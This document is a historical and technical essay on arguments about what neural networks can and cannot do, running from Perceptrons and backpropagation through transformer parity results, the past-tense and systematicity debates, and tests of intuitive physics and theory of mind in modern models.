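According to a popular story, *Perceptrons* proved that neural networks were hopeless and so ended research on them until the 1980s. Minsky encouraged this story in 1981, when he told the writer Jeremy Bernstein that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons "but our book put a stop to those".

Olazaran interviewed many of the people involved and found that two of the three main American groups had left neural networks before 1969. Bernard Widrow's group had struggled to train networks with several layers and was successfully using its methods on antennas and telephone lines. The group at the Stanford Research Institute gave up neural networks when its funding ran out in 1966 and built a robot instead. Rosenblatt carried on, but he had trouble paying for large machines. His main source of money was the Office of Naval Research, where Marvin Denicoff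 worked. Denicoff recalled that its grants were around $40,000 or $50,000. The Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, could give millions, but it gave the money to symbolic AI. Denicoff was certain that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before the book came out.

Minsky and Papert may still have contributed to the turn away from perceptrons that preceded their book, because many of their arguments were circulating by the mid-1960s. Minsky had also been a consultant to the Stanford group, and one of his students joined it as it turned to symbolic AI. Charles Rosen, a member of the group, recalled that Minsky "knocked the hell out of our perceptron business". In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) admits to "some hostility" behind the research and says they were driven partly by seeing funds wasted on misguided applications.

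Papert denies that he and Minsky wrote *Perceptrons* to kill neural networks. He retells the story as a version of "Snow White" in which symbolic AI sends the two of them to kill her sister, the study of neural networks, but they bring back the heart of a pig, which stands for the one-layer perceptron. He says that more than half of the book is about what perceptrons can do, and that other AI researchers used it as proof that all networks were bad. Networks were popular again by 1988, so he had good reason to play down the attack, and his denial is less convincing than his admission of hostility, which does him no credit.

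In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), Olazaran argues that the official version of the debate came from the rise of symbolic AI and its need for legitimacy. In his earlier thesis, he went further, claiming that nothing in the criticism in *Perceptrons* was intrinsically compelling. This can't be right about the theorems, which anyone can check, but it is right about the extension from one-layer perceptrons to all neural networks, which the book didn't prove. The book most likely deepened and prolonged the decline in neural network research rather than starting it. Stephen Grossberg, who worked on networks through those years, remembered its "dampening effects".

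### Backpropagation and the warning of 1988

In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published backpropagation, a practical way to train hidden units. Paul Werbos had worked out an equivalent method in the 1970s, but hardly anyone had adopted it. Rosenblatt had used the name "backpropagation" in 1962 for a procedure he couldn't analyze.

His units switched abruptly from 0 to 1, so a small change in a weight usually had no effect and gave no clue about which way to adjust it. Rumelhart and his colleagues replaced the abrupt switch with a smooth S-shaped curve. The network's error then changes gradually with every weight. Each hidden unit gets a share of the blame, calculated from the units it feeds:

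error of unit j = slope of j × Σ (error of unit k × weight from j to k), summed over the units k

The slope is how strongly unit j's output responds to a small change in its input.

Rumelhart and his colleagues claimed that Minsky and Papert's pessimism had been "misplaced". Training could in principle get stuck at a setting that no small change would improve, even though a better one existed, but they reported that this seldom mattered in practice.

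Minsky and Papert replied in a new prologue and epilogue to *Perceptrons* in 1988. They wrote that backpropagation was only a form of hill-climbing, or improvement by small steps, which researchers had long known to work on easy problems and to become impractical on large ones. Almost nobody had proved anything about which problems it could solve. They predicted that any single, uniform network would fail when enlarged, because a mind needs many small mechanisms of different kinds. That is a sufficiency claim as well as a prediction about scale. (In the same year, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that thought needs symbol structures, an objection that doesn't depend on a network's size.)

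Papert wrote in his essay that networks "scale very badly". He described one that learned to tell whether two binary digits were different, which is parity for two points. Training took 2,232 repetitions, although there are only four cases. He wrote that all the influential demonstrations were "toy-sized problems" that researchers could have run in 1970, and that no theory showed the results would hold at larger scale.

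Developers trained GPT-3, with its billions of parameters, by backpropagation. Poor stopping points haven't prevented such networks from improving as they grow, and the extension to many layers has proved productive rather than sterile. Papert's complaint about theory has held up better, because engineers learned mostly from building large networks that they work. The 2,232 repetitions also anticipate the efficiency claim. Minsky told Olazaran that "efficient" had meant a few thousand trials in the 1960s, and that a million was now "not so bad". Faster computers had made it practical to run more trials but had not reduced the number needed.

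The 1969 theorems on the limits of perceptrons still hold. Larger networks avoided those limits by using hidden layers that could combine information from the whole input.

### Parity in transformers

The parity question arose again with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In 2020 Michael Hahn proved two limits on its attention mechanism. The first applies to "hard" attention, where each attention head takes information only from the position with the highest score. Hahn showed that fixing a small fraction of the input symbols can direct every head to those symbols, so that the output depends on only a limited number of the remaining ones, however many there are. Much like a perceptron of limited order, the transformer then fails on parity because changing a symbol that has no effect on its output still changes the right answer.

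Real transformers use "soft" attention, which takes a weighted average over all positions. Hahn showed that if the attention scores stay within fixed bounds, changing one symbol in an input of length n shifts the output by an amount that shrinks roughly like 1/n. But flipping one bit always changes the parity. The outputs for odd and even strings therefore get closer together as inputs get longer, and the network can't assign high probability to the right answer for both.

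In 2022 David Chiang and Peter Cholak constructed a transformer that computes parity correctly at every input length, though by very small margins. They then widened the margins with layer normalization, a standard component that rescales the signals inside the network. Training may not find such a solution, however. In 2024 Hahn and Mark Rofin showed that transformers whose answers depend on every input symbol have isolated weight settings, where a slight change spoils the result. This helps explain why transformers trained on short parity problems tend to fail on longer ones. Researchers in 1969 also knew that a suitable network existed but didn't know how to train it.

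William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal published a broader limit in 2023. They compared transformers with circuits made of threshold gates, each of which outputs 1 if enough of its inputs are 1, rather like one of Rosenblatt's units. They assumed that the precision of the transformer's numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input length. Under that assumption, a circuit with a fixed number of layers can do everything the transformer does in a single pass, though the circuit may get wider as the input gets longer.

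Parity is within this limit, since the three hidden units described above are threshold gates and the same design works for any number of points. Connectedness, such as whether a list of roads contains a route from one town to another, is probably beyond it. A computer with a tiny memory can work this out step by step, but most complexity theorists believe that circuits of fixed depth can't solve every problem that such a computer can. If they're right, no transformer can find the answer in one pass for maps of every size. Nobody has proved them right, so this limit is less certain than Minsky and Papert's theorems.

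### What written steps change

The limit applies to a transformer that has to answer immediately. If it can write out intermediate steps, it can find the parity of 1011 by writing the running answer after each digit: odd, odd, even, odd. Each step depends only on the previous answer and the next digit, so the length of the string no longer matters much.

Merrill and Sabharwal showed that how much this helps depends on the number of steps. If the number grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the steps add little. If it grows in proportion to the length, a transformer with a small change to its normalization can imitate any finite-state machine. If it can grow as any fixed power of the length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time, the usual standard for a manageable computation.

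These results have limited implications for deployed systems because they describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, while a real model accepts inputs only up to some maximum length. For any fixed length, a large enough network can compute any yes/no function of its input, although it may have to be impractically large. The theorems therefore don't establish whether a model will solve a particular 50-digit problem. The positive results show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them or that a model will carry out a thousand steps without error. Puzzle experiments with reasoning models are a better test of that reliability.

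The theorems matter in practice for scaling because they distinguish two ways of making a system larger. Adding more steps in sequence removes the limit on a single pass, while adding more units to each layer doesn't. The steps can be extra layers rather than written output. In 2025 Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a transformer can solve the connectedness problem for networks of links if its number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input length. Doubling the input length then adds only a fixed number of layers.

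## 1986–2001: The argument that thought needs symbols

In 1986 Rumelhart and McClelland described the most disputed neural network of the 1980s in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*. They taught it the past tenses of 420 verbs. The part that learned was still a perceptron, trained with Rosenblatt's rule, although Rumelhart published backpropagation the same year. James McClelland was a psychologist who had worked with Rumelhart on how people recognize printed words.

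Psychologists cared about the past tense because of a mistake children make. A young child says "came" correctly at first, then starts saying "comed" or "camed", and later returns to "came". Adults don't say "comed", so the usual explanation was that the child had discovered a rule, "add -ed". Rumelhart and McClelland thought that behavior could follow a rule that isn't stored anywhere. The cells of a honeycomb, for example, are regular because balls of wax press against one another, not because the wax contains a description of the pattern.

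### The past-tense network

The network had 460 input units for the verb and 460 output units for its past tense, with an adjustable weight between every input and every output. Rumelhart and McClelland coded each word as a set of overlapping three-sound pieces, so "came" became start-k-a, k-a-m and a-m-end. Each unit stood for a combination of sound features found in such pieces.

Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the network on ten very common verbs, going through the list ten times. They then added 410 more and went through all 420 another 190 times. Soon after they added the new verbs, the network went through a stage like the children's, in which forms like "comed" were stronger than the correct ones. By the end of training, it made almost no errors on these verbs. It also produced "wept" and "clung" for verbs that weren't in its training set. They concluded that a child doesn't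 need to work out what the rules are, "nor even that there are rules".

Two years later Pinker and Prince published a long critique, *On Language and Connectionism*. They called this position eliminative connectionism, since it removes rules from the explanation of the mind. They contrasted it with implementational connectionism, in which networks are the hardware that runs the mind's rules. They made eight charges against the model, including that it couldn't represent certain words, that it could learn rules found in no human language, and that it hadn't mastered the past tense.

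Rumelhart and McClelland tested their model on 86 new verbs, and some of its answers were odd. It turned "type" into "typted", and it offered "membled" for "mail" and "toureder" for "tour" alongside the correct forms. For six regular verbs, including "jump" and "warm", it had no strong answer. Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, report Pinker and Prince's estimate that the model preferred the right form for about 67% of verbs. This figure probably refers to the 48 of 72 new regular verbs for which the correct form was the only strong candidate. It is a strict score because it excludes another 12 verbs for which the correct form was one of several strong candidates.

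The three-sound pieces also caused problems. Oykangand, an Australian language, has the words "algal" (straight) and "algalgal" (ramrod straight). Both break into the same set of pieces, so the network couldn't tell them apart. "Slit" and "silt" share no pieces, although they differ only in the order of two sounds. The network could also easily have learned to form the past tense by saying the verb backward, so that "brag" became "garb", a rule found in no language.

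The most damaging objection concerned the order of training. Eight of the first ten verbs were irregular. The network began to prefer forms like "comed" when the other 410 were added, which made 80% of the verbs regular. So the childlike stage came from a change the experimenters made to the data. Rumelhart and McClelland admitted exaggerating how abrupt the change was, but defended it by arguing that young children's vocabularies do grow explosively. Pinker and Prince replied with evidence that the proportion of regular verbs children hear stays constant, and that children's early vocabularies don't lean toward irregular verbs. If that's right, the network didn't explain why children go through this stage.

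In Pinker and Prince's own theory, a rule adds the regular ending to any verb, while memory supplies the irregular forms and sometimes extends them to similar verbs. Prasada and Pinker (1993), in *Generalisation of Regular and Irregular Morphological Patterns*, tested this with invented verbs. People readily accepted "splung" as the past of "spling", which sounds like "fling" and "cling", but not "nust" as the past of "nist". They added the regular ending just as reliably to the strange verb "ploamph" as to the ordinary-sounding "plip". Whether the 1986 network added the regular ending, however, depended heavily on how similar a new verb was to the verbs it was trained on.

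McClelland and Patterson replied that the sound and meaning of a verb affect people's regular forms too, and that children acquire these forms gradually, as one would expect of a network. Later experiments by Adam Albright and Bruce Hayes supported the claim about sound, since people were surer of some regular forms than of others. But Albright and Hayes explained this with a model that used only rules, many of them narrow, and gave each rule its own confidence score. Graded behavior therefore doesn't show that the mind lacks rules, though it counts against a single rule that treats all verbs alike.

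### The past tense with modern networks

Kirov and Cotterell repeated the exercise with a kind of network that engineers had developed for translation. It read each word one sound at a time and wrote its answer the same way, so it could handle "algalgal". They trained it on about 80% of a list of 4,039 verbs and kept the mixture the same throughout. It got 99.8% of the training verbs right, and 98.9% of the regular verbs in an unseen test set. It got only 29% of the unseen irregular verbs right, but it never produced blends like "ated", and its mistakes on these verbs were all forms like "throwed", which a person who had never met the verb would say.

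The network didn't reproduce children's overall pattern of getting irregular verbs right, then wrong, then right again. But it did switch back and forth between right and wrong forms of individual verbs during training, as some studies have found children do. Kirov and Cotterell concluded that their network overcame most of Pinker and Prince's criticisms, but not the one about unnatural rules, because it could probably learn such rules too.

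Kirov and Cotterell also claimed that their network matched how people treat invented verbs slightly better than Albright and Hayes's rules did. Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater (2019), in *Are we there yet?*, found that this depended on the random weights the network started with. They trained 20 copies with different starting weights. All were accurate on real verbs, but for regular forms of invented verbs, their correlation with people's choices ranged from 0.15 to 0.56. Kirov and Cotterell had trained just one network for this comparison, and its correlation was near the top of the range.

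People also differ in their answers, so Corkery and colleagues next treated 50 networks as 50 participants and pooled their responses. The old rule-based model still fit the human data better on six of eight measures. Answers for invented verbs were closest to people's after only a tenth of the networks' training, when the networks got 6.5% of real irregular verbs right.

Learning the past tense is thus no longer a good example of something that networks can't do, though in 2019 the evidence that they do it as people do was poor. In an online discussion in September 1988, Pinker and Prince wrote that they had never claimed that such networks couldn't learn the past-tense rule in principle. Looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) found it unclear who had won the debate, but they thought that the network's core ideas had spread widely in the study of language.

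### Why are minds systematic?

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn also published their critique of connectionism in 1988. They didn't examine any particular network's errors, because they thought that the approach left out something general about thought. Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, set out the features of thought on which their argument relies:

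- **Productivity.** People can think an unlimited number of thoughts, if we ignore the limits of memory and lifespan.
- **Systematicity.** Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.
- **Compositionality.** "John", "loves" and "Mary" mean the same in both thoughts, which is why the thoughts are related in meaning.
- **Coherent inference.** Anyone who can infer "it's raining" from "it's raining and it's cold" can make the same kind of inference about any other pair of facts.

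Productivity is the easiest of these to dispute, because it assumes that people could in principle have infinitely many thoughts, and nobody ever has. Systematicity doesn't need that assumption. It requires only that no one has a "punctate" mind, which can think that John loves Mary but can't think that Mary loves John.

A symbolic system explains all four. It represents the first thought as something like LOVES(John, Mary), which has the symbols for John, Mary and loving as parts. A system that can build this structure has what it needs to build LOVES(Mary, John). Its rules of inference also apply to the structure, so a rule that takes "A and B" and returns A works whatever A and B are. In the kind of network that Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind, one unit might stand for "A and B" and excite another that stands for A. That connection doesn't ensure that the network can infer C from "C and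 D".

Fodor and Pylyshyn then presented connectionists with a dilemma. If a network has no symbols with parts, it doesn't explain why thought is systematic. If it has them, it is merely a way of building a symbolic system, much as a circuit diagram describes a way of building a computer. They had "no principled objection" to the second kind of network, but they considered its inner workings "irrelevant for psychological theory".

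They accepted that a network could behave systematically by implementing a symbolic system. Their objection was about explaining why all human minds are systematic.

Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, illustrate the difference with a tiny language that has only four sentences. With names filled in, they might be:

John loves John.
John loves Mary.
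Mary loves John.
Mary loves Mary.

The simplest way to store this language is as a list. A mind with the list would be perfectly systematic, because it would have every combination. But if every mind we met had exactly these four sentences, the list wouldn't explain why, since a list could just as easily leave out the third sentence. In a symbolic analysis, a sentence consists of a name, "loves" and a name. Two names give these four sentences and no others, and a third name would bring the total to nine.

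This is a good argument for describing the language with symbols, but it shows less about the speakers' minds. Goodale and Mascarenhas note that the speakers might well store the four sentences as a list. They also concede in a footnote that a symbolic system can be punctate, for example if its designer adds a condition that only John may come first. They reply that this would complicate the system and would need some special reason, so symbolic systems are systematic "by default". That seems true of the systems logicians usually write down, but it's less obvious that evolution or a child's learning starts from the same defaults.

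Critics have also questioned how systematic people are. Griffiths and colleagues point out that people's knowledge of the world interferes with their judgments of whether an argument is valid, which wouldn't happen if human inference depended only on the form of the premises. But this interference doesn't leave anyone with a punctate mind, one that can think some thoughts but not others with closely related structures, so Fodor and Pylyshyn's main example still holds.

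### Smolensky's reply

Paul Smolensky, a leading connectionist, agreed that systematicity needs an explanation and that networks don't automatically provide one. He proposed tensor product representations, which store a structure as a pattern of activity across a network's units, and set them out most fully in 1990.

Suppose that each word has a vector, which is just a list of numbers:

dogs = (1, 2)
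cats = (3, 1)

Adding the two vectors gives (4, 3) whichever animal is chasing the other. So Smolensky also gave each role in the sentence a vector:

chaser = (1, 1)
chased = (1, −1)

To bind a word (the "filler") to a role, multiply every number in the word's vector by every number in the role's vector. This is the tensor product, written ⊗. Each binding here has four numbers, shown as two rows:

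dogs ⊗ chaser = [1, 1; 2, 2]
cats ⊗ chased = [3, −3; 1, −1]

The semicolon marks the start of the second row. Adding the two bindings, position by position, gives the whole structure:

dogs chase cats = [4, −2; 3, 1]

Swapping the roles gives a different result:

cats ⊗ chaser = [3, 3; 1, 1]
dogs ⊗ chased = [1, −1; 2, −2]
cats chase dogs = [4, 2; 3, −1]

The network can also recover the parts. To find the chaser, it multiplies each row by the chaser vector, entry by entry, then adds the products and halves the sum. For "dogs chase cats", the first row gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1 and the second gives (3 + 1)/2 = 2, which together form the vector for dogs. The chased vector gives (4 + 2)/2 = 3 and (3 − 1)/2 = 1, which form the vector for cats. These are weighted sums, so ordinary units can compute them.

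A network that represents sentences this way can represent "cats chase dogs" if it can represent "dogs chase cats", because it uses the same vectors and operations for both. However, if a filler is itself a whole sentence, as in "Mary thinks that dogs chase cats", the network must multiply the filler's four numbers by another role vector, and each further level of nesting multiplies the number of units again.

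Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 with two main objections. The first was that a tensor product doesn't actually contain its parts. The written sentence "dogs chase cats" contains the word "dogs", but the network represents the sentence with units whose values are 4, −2, 3 and 1, and the pattern for dogs (1, 2) isn't among them. A mathematician can break the sum up into dogs and cats, but also in countless other ways. Fodor and McLaughlin argued that parts that aren't present can't cause anything, so they can't explain how the mind moves from one thought to the next.

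That objection isn't very convincing, because other units can use fixed weights to recover the vector for dogs and respond to it. The information about who is chasing whom therefore affects what the network does next, even though no single unit or group of units holds the word "dogs".

Their second objection was stronger. Connectionism does not require a network to use tensor products, and other networks could represent "dogs chase cats" without being able to represent "cats chase dogs". Smolensky had shown that a network can be systematic, but Fodor and McLaughlin wanted to know why minds *have* to be. Symbolic theorists face a milder version of this problem, since they must also rule out systems with odd restrictions like the one on John. Smolensky had avoided one side of the dilemma by giving his network structured representations without storing symbols as separate pieces. He had not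 explained why a brain would adopt his scheme, which is partly why researchers later looked for signs of it in networks that had learned from data.

### Marcus and the odd numbers

In 1998 Gary Marcus, a former student of Pinker's, offered a simpler test that doesn't depend on what counts as an explanation. He trained networks to copy their input. The inputs were even numbers in binary, with one unit for each digit:

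0010 → 0010
0110 → 0110
1010 → 1010

He then gave them an odd number, such as 1111. People who have seen a few of these examples usually answer 1111, but the networks answered 1110.

The reason lies in the training rule. In its simplest form:

change in weight = learning rate × error × input

Even numbers in binary always end in 0, so the last input unit was always 0 during training, and the weights leading out of it never changed. The correct value for the last output unit was also always 0, so it learned to produce 0 whatever the other digits were. The other output units learned to copy their digits, but each unit had its own weights, so nothing they learned carried over to the last one. Backpropagation doesn't help, because hidden units also learn nothing from an input that is always 0.

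Marcus argued in *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) that people succeed because they learn a relation between variables, f(x) = x, and can put anything in the place of x. Scaling up with more hidden units or more even numbers will not solve the problem. A larger training set might solve it by including some odd numbers, but then the network would no longer be generalizing to something it hadn't seen.

All the networks' training examples fit both "copy the number" and "copy the first three digits and write 0", so following the second rule was not irrational. People prefer the first because of their inductive bias and what they already know about copying. A different design can give a network a similar preference. For example, if a single unit represents the whole number, with an activity of 6 for six and 7 for seven, one connection with a weight of 1 copies odd and even numbers equally well.

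Marcus accepted this but said that such a unit is a variable, so the network implements the kind of operation he thought necessary. He objected to networks without variables, and the book's subtitle describes its aim as integrating connectionism with cognitive science. But he could say that any successful network implements variables, which makes his view hard to refute by testing behavior alone. It does predict that researchers who look inside a successful network will find variables. Transformers may be an example, since Griffiths and colleagues compare the transformer's attention mechanism to the way a symbolic computer looks things up in memory.

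### Babies and "wo fe wo"

Marcus also wanted to show that people can use variables before they have learned much language. In 1999 he and three colleagues played two minutes of artificial speech to seven-month-old babies. Some heard three-syllable sentences with the pattern ABA, such as "ga ti ga" and "li na li". Others heard ABB, such as "ga ti ti" and "li na na".

The babies then heard sentences made of new syllables, some with the pattern ABA ("wo fe wo") and some with ABB ("wo fe fe"). A light flashed beside the loudspeaker, and the experimenters measured how long each baby looked toward it while a sentence repeated. In the first experiment, 15 of the 16 babies looked longer when the sentence had the unfamiliar pattern.

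Since the syllables were new, the babies couldn't have used statistics about which syllable follows which. A second experiment ruled out some cues from the sounds within the syllables. A third compared AAB with ABB, which both contain a doubled syllable, so the babies couldn't have told them apart just by detecting one. Marcus and his colleagues concluded that babies extract rules with variables, such as "the first item is the same as the third". They also reported that a simple recurrent network, which predicts each syllable from the earlier ones, failed the test.

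Connectionists replied within months. Mark Seidenberg and Jeffrey Elman pointed out that a seven-month-old has already heard a great deal of speech, while the network had no such experience. They first trained a similar network, using many different syllables, to indicate whether each syllable was the same as the one before. The network could then tell the two patterns apart in new syllables. Marcus objected that the correct answers used in training were themselves produced by a rule about sameness. McClelland and David Plaut argued more generally that how far a network generalizes depends on how its inputs are coded. Nobody knew how babies code syllables, so the experiment couldn't show that babies needed variables. This is a fair point, although a code that already made sameness explicit would provide much of what Marcus attributed to rules.

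The result is now less secure. In 2022 Andreea Geambasu and colleagues published a close replication in four laboratories, with 96 seven-month-olds, the original recordings and the same method. The babies looked equally long at both patterns. Other experiments have found that babies can learn such patterns, though the results overall are mixed, so the failed replication doesn't show that they can't. But it makes the 1999 study weak support for the claim that people have variables from infancy. Marcus's argument about odd numbers doesn't depend on that study, because anyone can check it by training a network.

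## 2017–2026: Whether learning needs built-in knowledge of objects and minds

Marcus argued that babies can represent variables, and the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke argues that they also have knowledge about the world. According to her theory of core knowledge, people have separate systems for thinking about objects, agents, number and space, which are either innate or develop very early. Babies expect objects to be solid and to go on existing when hidden, and they expect agents to have goals and pursue them efficiently. In studies that measure how long babies look at things, such abilities appear at about ten weeks of age on average. Adults surveyed for *A cross-cultural investigation of people’s intuitive beliefs about the origins of cognition* guessed that they appear at about two and a half years.

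Renée Baillargeon, Spelke and Stanley Wasserman published one of the best-known of these experiments in 1985. Five-month-olds watched a screen swing back and forth through a half-circle, like a drawbridge, until they lost interest. The experimenters then put a box behind the screen, in its path. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box and stopped when it reached the box. In the impossible event, the screen carried on through the full half-circle, as if the box had vanished. The babies looked longer at the impossible event, although they had just lost interest in that same movement. They seem to have remembered the hidden box and expected it to stop the screen.

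Two years later, Baillargeon checked whether babies simply like a screen that swings further, and found no such preference in babies who saw the two movements without a box. Other cases are less clear. In *Actions Seen through Babies’ Eyes*, nine-month-olds watched an agent go repeatedly to one of two objects, and they looked mostly at that object. The other object was still fairly new to them when the test began, so novelty alone could have made them look at it longer. Even a clear result at five months doesn't show that the knowledge is innate, because babies that age could have learned it from watching objects.

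### Towers and igloos

Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) used this research to criticize neural networks in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, which a journal published in 2017 with replies from other researchers. Lake and colleagues called the early knowledge of objects and agents "start-up software" and described it as a set of intuitive theories. An intuitive theory is a causal model of things, their properties and how they affect one another. Someone with an intuitive theory of physics can predict that a tower of blocks will fall, explain why, and say what would happen if the blocks were glued together or made of lead.

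A network can make the same prediction without such a theory. Facebook's PhysNet was as accurate as people at predicting from photographs whether a small tower would fall. But it needed between 100,000 and 200,000 training scenes, all with two to four blocks, and could make only that prediction.

Intuitive psychology works in a similar way. If B stops A from reaching a box, B seems to be hindering A. If the box contains something harmful and A doesn't know, B is helping. If A knows and wants it anyway, B is being paternalistic. A list of visual cues needs another exception for each case, while a model of what A believes and wants covers all of them.

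Lake and colleagues wrote that, besides these two theories, deep learning mostly lacked causal models in general, compositionality (making new concepts out of known parts), learning-to-learn (using old tasks to learn new ones faster), and a way to combine slow planning with fast habits.

One of their examples was handwriting. People who see a new letter once can recognize other people's versions of it, break it into strokes, write it themselves and invent similar letters. Networks could read handwritten digits about as well as people, but the standard training set contained 6,000 examples of each digit.

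Their other example was Frostbite, a 1983 Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. DeepMind's DQN, a network that learned from the screen and the score, played for about 924 hours and still got less than 10% of the score of a professional gamer who had practiced for two hours. Later versions of DQN reached 83% and 96%, but the version that reached 83% was below 3.5% after two hours, while random play gets about 1.5%. Ullman and Tenenbaum, two of the four authors, each watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube. Within 20 minutes of practice they scored 7,810 and 6,710, compared with the professional's average of 4,335. Their scores came from single games rather than averages, so the comparison favors them, but the difference in practice time is too large for that to matter much.

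People can also switch immediately to a new goal, such as getting the lowest possible score or beating a friend by just a little so as not to embarrass them. DQN would need retraining to do this.

One reviewer objected that DQN started from scratch, whereas people bring years of experience to the game. Lake and colleagues agreed and said this was their point. They also said they took no position on whether the "start-up software" is innate. Their paper therefore makes claims about efficiency and sufficiency, but does not claim that this knowledge is impossible to learn from experience.

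### The replies

Botvinick, Barrett and colleagues (2017) replied for DeepMind in *Building Machines that Learn and Think for Themselves*. They accepted the list of ingredients but wanted machines to learn their own models of the world. They argued that engineers can build in physics and psychology because sciences of both exist to copy from, but nobody has a comparable theory of Japanese cuisine or ice skating. Lake had written a program that learned letters from one example, but he had built in the idea of a pen stroke. Botvinick and colleagues remarked that this knowledge came from the designer's own "pretraining". They were happy to build in more general assumptions, for example that an object is the same wherever it appears in a picture.

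Hansen and colleagues, including McClelland, argued in *Building on prior knowledge without building it in* that evolution can't have prepared people for writing, which is too recent. They thought that experienced learners bring knowledge from earlier learning to a new task. DQN had no such knowledge, because its designers trained it from scratch on every Atari game. They suggested training networks on many related tasks, much as a chess student also learns to predict the opponent's moves and hears a teacher explain the tactics.

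Everyone in this debate agreed that a fast learner needs prior knowledge, but they disagreed about whether engineers should supply it. Developers have since taken the approach that the replies recommended, with language models that learn a great deal from text before anyone gives them a particular task. This doesn't settle how much data such learning takes, or whether the knowledge holds up when someone changes the test slightly.

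### Measuring surprise in video models

In 2022 Botvinick and three colleagues at DeepMind tried a compromise. Their network, PLATO, learned to predict what would happen next in simple animations, but it received each frame already divided into objects. They then showed it pairs of videos that were the same except that something impossible happened in one of them. Researchers call the network's prediction error its surprise, by analogy with babies' looking times:

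surprise score = error on the impossible video − error on the possible one

A positive score counts as a correct answer, so guessing gets 50%. Engineers designed PLATO to represent objects separately, and it learned from video how objects behave. After as little as 28 hours of training video, it could tell the test videos apart, while similar networks that didn't represent objects separately did poorly.

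Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, tested Meta's V-JEPA, a model with no built-in representation of objects. V-JEPA learns from ordinary videos with parts hidden. One part of the network turns the video into lists of numbers, and another part predicts the numbers for the hidden parts. Predicting these numbers instead of the missing pixels lets the model ignore details that nobody could predict, such as the exact flicker of leaves.

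V-JEPA chose correctly in 98% of pairs on IntPhys, a set of simple computer-generated scenes, but scored only 66% and 62% on two other tests. On the private IntPhys test videos, it did at least as well as people recruited online. Garrido and colleagues concluded that core knowledge doesn't have to be hardwired.

V-JEPA learned that objects persist without having built-in knowledge of objects. It still had a useful bias, since a network that predicted pixels did little better than an untrained one, though this bias is far more general than Spelke's systems. But V-JEPA was close to chance on solidity and collisions, and Lake and colleagues report that two-month-old babies expect objects to be solid. The result also provides little evidence about how babies acquire their expectations.

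The amount of data is harder to judge. A version trained on only 128 hours of unique video still scored over 70% on every property tested on IntPhys. A newborn is awake for about that long in its first two or three weeks. But the training repeated each clip about 2,000 times, for a total equivalent to 30 years of video.

### Harder videos

Four months later, some of the same researchers published a harder test, *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025), with 1,416 realistic videos that include shadows, cluttered backgrounds and moving cameras. Each scene has four versions. In one scene, two versions show a ball rolling down a path and either bouncing off a brick or rolling through it. The other two show the same movements without the brick, so rolling straight on is possible and bouncing is impossible. A model therefore can't succeed by learning that one kind of movement is always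 impossible.

The V-JEPA model that had scored 98% on the old test scored 54% on this one. Its successor, V-JEPA 2, scored highest among the models at 58%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 56%. People scored 96%. Some of the difference may come from limited memory rather than a poor grasp of physics, since the videos last about ten seconds and objects often go out of sight, while V-JEPA usually processes three or four seconds at a time. But a model that can't keep track of a hidden object for more than a few seconds has little object permanence.

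Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, asked whether the models had been trained on the wrong videos. They trained V-JEPA on 472 hours of video from cameras worn on the heads of three young children. It scored 50% on IntPhys 2, while V-JEPA 2, trained on more than a million hours of video, scored 52% in their test. They concluded that changing the amount and kind of video may not be enough, and that a learner might need to act on objects as well as watch them. They may be right, but when every model scores near chance, the test can't show which videos are better for training. Even combined, the three children's recordings amount to only a small part of what one child sees.

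*The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) later used probes to look for knowledge in the models that the surprise score might miss. Probes are small classifiers trained to read an answer from a network's internal activity. On IntPhys 2, probes on every video model scored roughly 55% to 68%, far below their results on older tests.

A correct answer can also come from the wrong part of the picture. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, marked where and when each impossible event became visible, then measured the errors only there. They applied this to an early stage of a V-JEPA model that they were training on video from babies' head cameras, using 150 pairs from PLATO's test:

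| | Correct at the marked place | Wrong at the marked place |
|---|---|---|
| Correct over the whole picture | 47 | 19 |
| Wrong over the whole picture | 24 | 60 |

In 19 of the 66 pairs that the usual method counts as correct, the extra surprise was somewhere else. For objects moving along continuous paths, the model Su and colleagues trained fell from about 80% to 54% under the stricter measure. A larger V-JEPA model rose from 68% to 73%, so the usual method can also underestimate what a model has learned.

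These results don't establish a permanent limit. *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies* (2026), as its title indicates, reports a newer result in which models match human accuracy on video physics but use different strategies. That would answer the claim that such models can't match people at the task, but not the claim that they don't explain how people do it.

### Sam and the popcorn

Psychologists call the ability to reason about what others believe and want theory of mind. The usual test is a story about a false belief. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. Where will Sally look? Children generally start to answer "in the basket" at about age four.

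Early in 2023 Michal Kosinski of Stanford claimed that language models could do about as well as nine-year-olds on such tests. In one of his stories, a bag of popcorn has a label that says "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before, reads the label. The model correctly answered that she thinks the bag contains chocolate.

Tomer Ullman replied within weeks in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023). He made the bag transparent so that Sam could see the popcorn, but the model still answered that she believed the bag was full of chocolate. It made the same mistake when Sam couldn't read.

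Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the transparent-bag story a little at a time to find out why models fail. They found that models often didn't infer that someone who sees a transparent container recognizes what's in it. Knowing that people believe what they see is a large part of understanding beliefs, so this failure bears on theory of mind, even if one could also call it a gap in common sense.

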